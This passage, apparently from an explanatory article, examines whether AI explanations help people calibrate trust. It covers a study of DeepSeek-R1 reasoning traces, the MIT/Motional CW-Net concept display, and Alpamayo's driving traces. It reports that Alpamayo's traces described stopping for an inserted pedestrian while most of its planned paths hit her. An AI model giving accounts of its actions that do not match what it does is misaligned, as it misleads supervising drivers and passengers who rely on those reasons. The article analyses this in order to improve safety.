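Viewers of a driving video can catch some errors by looking at the road. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) studied people who could check very little. They gave high-school graduates difficult science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, along with answers from the language model DeepSeek-R1, half of which were wrong. Each participant judged eight answers and earned a small bonus for each correct judgment.

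The researchers split the participants into five groups of 25. One group saw only the answers, and the other four also saw some form of explanation. The acceptance rates below follow from the paper's precision and recall figures.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| The model's full reasoning trace | 76% | 55% |
| A summary of the trace | 65% | 52% |
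| An argument that the answer is right | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues describe reasoning traces as "persuasive but not informative", because they increased acceptance of the model's answers overall, from 57.3 to 64.5 per cent. Their own figures are kinder to the traces than that. Nearly all of the increase came from right answers, while people accepted wrong ones about as often as before. The researchers also calculated false trust:

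false trust = wrong answers accepted ÷ all answers accepted

People accepted wrong answers 41.9 per cent of the time with the trace and 47.3 per cent with no explanation, so the traces did not increase acceptance of wrong answers. The one-sided argument looks more worrying because it raised acceptance by five points. But each percentage in the table is based on about 100 judgments, so a difference of five or six points could easily be chance.

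These results are a loose guide to how passengers would respond in a car. A full DeepSeek-R1 trace can be several pages long, which gives a careful reader some chance of spotting a bad step. Alpamayo's traces are short and cite only reasons for the decision, so they are closer to the one-sided argument. Showing arguments for and against an answer did best at stopping people from accepting wrong ones, but a passenger has no time to weigh both sides when another car is cutting in.

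### The Motional and MIT system

In September 2026, researchers at MIT and the robotaxi developer Motional described in *Nature* a different way of explaining a self-driving car's decisions. Their Concept-Wrapper Network, or CW-Net, displays a short list of concepts rather than sentences. Each concept, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist", appears with a number showing how strongly it is active.

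Kenny (2024), the first public version of the paper, sets out how it works. Motional's original planner generates 146 possible paths, and the network computes a list of internal features for each path in the current scene. A final component turns these features into a score, and the car follows the path with the best score. CW-Net replaces that last step with two:

features of a path → concepts → score

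When the planner compares a path that drives on with one that stops, a classifier might give the first path 0.9 for "approaching stopped vehicle", and the new scoring component might lower that path's score as a result. The researchers trained only these two parts and left the rest of the planner unchanged. Half of the training loss rewarded correct concepts, and the other half rewarded choosing the same path as the original planner. Tomov (2026) reports in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* that driving performance changed by less than 1 per cent.

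Unlike Alpamayo's planner, which can bypass the trace, CW-Net's scoring component gets information about the scene only through the concepts, so the choice of path has to depend on them. Tomov, one of the paper's senior researchers, contrasts this with natural-language explanations that are "understandable but may not be accurate".

This guarantee has limits. The 2024 versions of CW-Net had only eight or ten concepts, and neither list included construction cones, so CW-Net could not have given Alpamayo's reason for nudging left in the construction clip. The concepts also affect only which of the 146 paths the car chooses, not which paths are available. Finally, a concept's number could be a real cause of the decision and still have a misleading name, because training also rewards matching the old planner's choices. A small change in the "intersection" number, for example, could come to represent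 something that has no label of its own.

The concepts can also be wrong about the road. In Kenny's tests on held-back data, average precision was 0.23, so the concepts the classifier reported were usually absent. The researchers attribute this partly to an experimental planner that had never learned to tell some of the concepts apart. Such an error can be useful to an engineer, as in the earlier example of the driver's litter bin, because if the planner acts on a mistaken concept, the display shows the mistake that affected the driving.

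On the test track, the car kept stopping near a traffic cone, and its safety driver assumed the cone was the cause. When the researchers removed the cone, the car still stopped. The display showed "approaching stopped vehicle", though no vehicle was there. A passenger judging by plausibility would have dismissed the displayed explanation and blamed the cone.

In another test, the car repeatedly stopped for a cyclist. The safety driver took this to mean that the planner had accounted for the cyclist, but the display showed little activity for the cyclist concept. The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* explains that the car's perception system had detected the cyclist, but nobody had configured the experimental planner to use that information. A backup braking system was overriding unsafe paths. The safety driver became more cautious around the cyclist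 before anyone had worked this out.

This is the clearest example of an explanation correcting someone's trust by lowering it. The car's behaviour looked perfect, and an accurate description of it, such as "stopping for the cyclist", would have left the driver overconfident. But a poor classifier could also have produced a low number, and the investigators had to do more work to find the cause. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* suggests that a safety driver with this information could slow down or take over sooner in similar situations.

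### Did the concepts help other people?

The researchers also ran studies online, because a few incidents with professional safety drivers can't show how well the explanations work for other people. In the 2024 version, 120 people watched videos of three surprising events from the road tests. Half saw CW-Net's explanation, and the rest read only that the car had learned from human demonstrations. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed with the safety driver's original, mistaken belief about the event. People who had seen CW-Net's explanation agreed less.

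The test was easy, though, because the driver's belief was wrong in all three events. Explanations that made people doubt everything would have produced the same result. A fairer test would also include events in which the driver was right. One of the three cases also used a simpler variant of the system, in which the concepts ran alongside the planner and had no effect on its decisions. People had no way to tell that this explanation was not guaranteed to reflect the planner's reasons.

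The *Nature* version added better tests. According to The Rundown, one study involved nine Motional experts and 30 non-experts, and another, which analysed 99 people, compared CW-Net's concepts with information about speed and steering. The concepts helped people predict what the car would do, including in surprising events. Predicting the car's behaviour is much closer to trusting it the right amount than liking its explanations is. But a person was driving the car in the clips used for the larger study, and neither study tested whether anyone would take over in time to prevent a crash. The researchers also found that drivers needed time to interpret the numbers, and warn that a display in an ordinary car must not distract people.

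### A good reason for bad driving

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have examined how Alpamayo's traces affect passengers. People have rated the traces and compared them with planned paths, but only as reviewers of recordings. Nobody seems to have measured whether hearing the traces leads people to rely on the car more when it drives well and less when it drives badly.

The research on other cars also leaves out the most dangerous combination, a wrong action with a correct reason. Kaufman and colleagues chose not to test it because they thought it implausible that a car would produce one. But Theodoridis and colleagues found almost exactly this combination in Alpamayo when they inserted pedestrians close to the car. The traces described stopping for the pedestrian, but most of the paths hit her.

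A spoken explanation could delay braking by a driver who is supervising such a car. At 10 metres per second, the car covers 15 metres in the second and a half or so that a voice takes to say "stopping for the pedestrian". If the pedestrian is 20 metres ahead and the driver waits for the end of the sentence to see whether the car brakes, she has 5 metres left. Even if she then reacts instantly, stopping in that distance takes a deceleration of 10 metres per second squared, around the limit for an ordinary car on a dry road. Without the voice, she might have braked as soon as she saw the pedestrian. The sentence wouldn't help her judge the danger either, because in the tests with inserted pedestrians, similar sentences accompanied both safe and unsafe plans.

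Kaufman and colleagues cite evidence that people are slow to trust a system that performs poorly, even when it explains itself. This should protect passengers from a car that drives badly every day, but it is less likely to protect them from one that drives well for months, giving a sensible explanation each time, and then fails in a rare situation while giving an equally sensible one. Kaufman and colleagues also cite work in which non-experts tended to miss errors in explanations and believed the system anyway.

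### What should the car tell people?

There is still a good case for telling passengers something. Unexplained sudden braking is unsettling, and a passenger who grabs the wheel from a car that was driving well can cause an accident. The most useful part of an explanation may be the announced manoeuvre. If the car announces that it will stop and then doesn't slow down, a passenger with enough time can notice the mismatch and act on it, even if the stated cause is false. In *Drive the Thoughts*, paths that didn't match a reliable trace were much more likely to be unsafe than paths that did.

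Telling passengers why the car is acting is harder to justify than telling them what it is doing. The reason makes the announcement more satisfying and can direct someone's attention to a hazard. Kaufman and colleagues describe an earlier simulator study by Koo and colleagues in which people drove more safely when they heard both what the car was doing and why. But people preferred to hear only the reason, without the description of the car's action, which they could check more easily. Passengers' preferences are therefore a poor guide to which explanations keep them safe.

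Alpamayo's trace about the construction cones takes more than four seconds to read aloud, and the car may have finished its nudge by then. A short announcement before the manoeuvre would be more useful, with the reason available afterwards for anyone who wants it. It may also help to show passengers how uncertain the system is, because they can't tell this from a trace that is equally fluent in easy and difficult scenes.

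The harm from trusting a car too much also depends on whether the person has to supervise it. A robotaxi passenger usually can't take over, so too much trust mainly affects whether she chooses to ride. The driver of a car like the Mercedes-Benz CLA, which currently doesn't explain its decisions, has to supervise it, and too much trust could make her brake too late. Until someone has tested reasoning traces on drivers in a car that sometimes fails, a manufacturer would have better grounds for announcing manoeuvres to drivers than for also giving reasons it hasn't checked.
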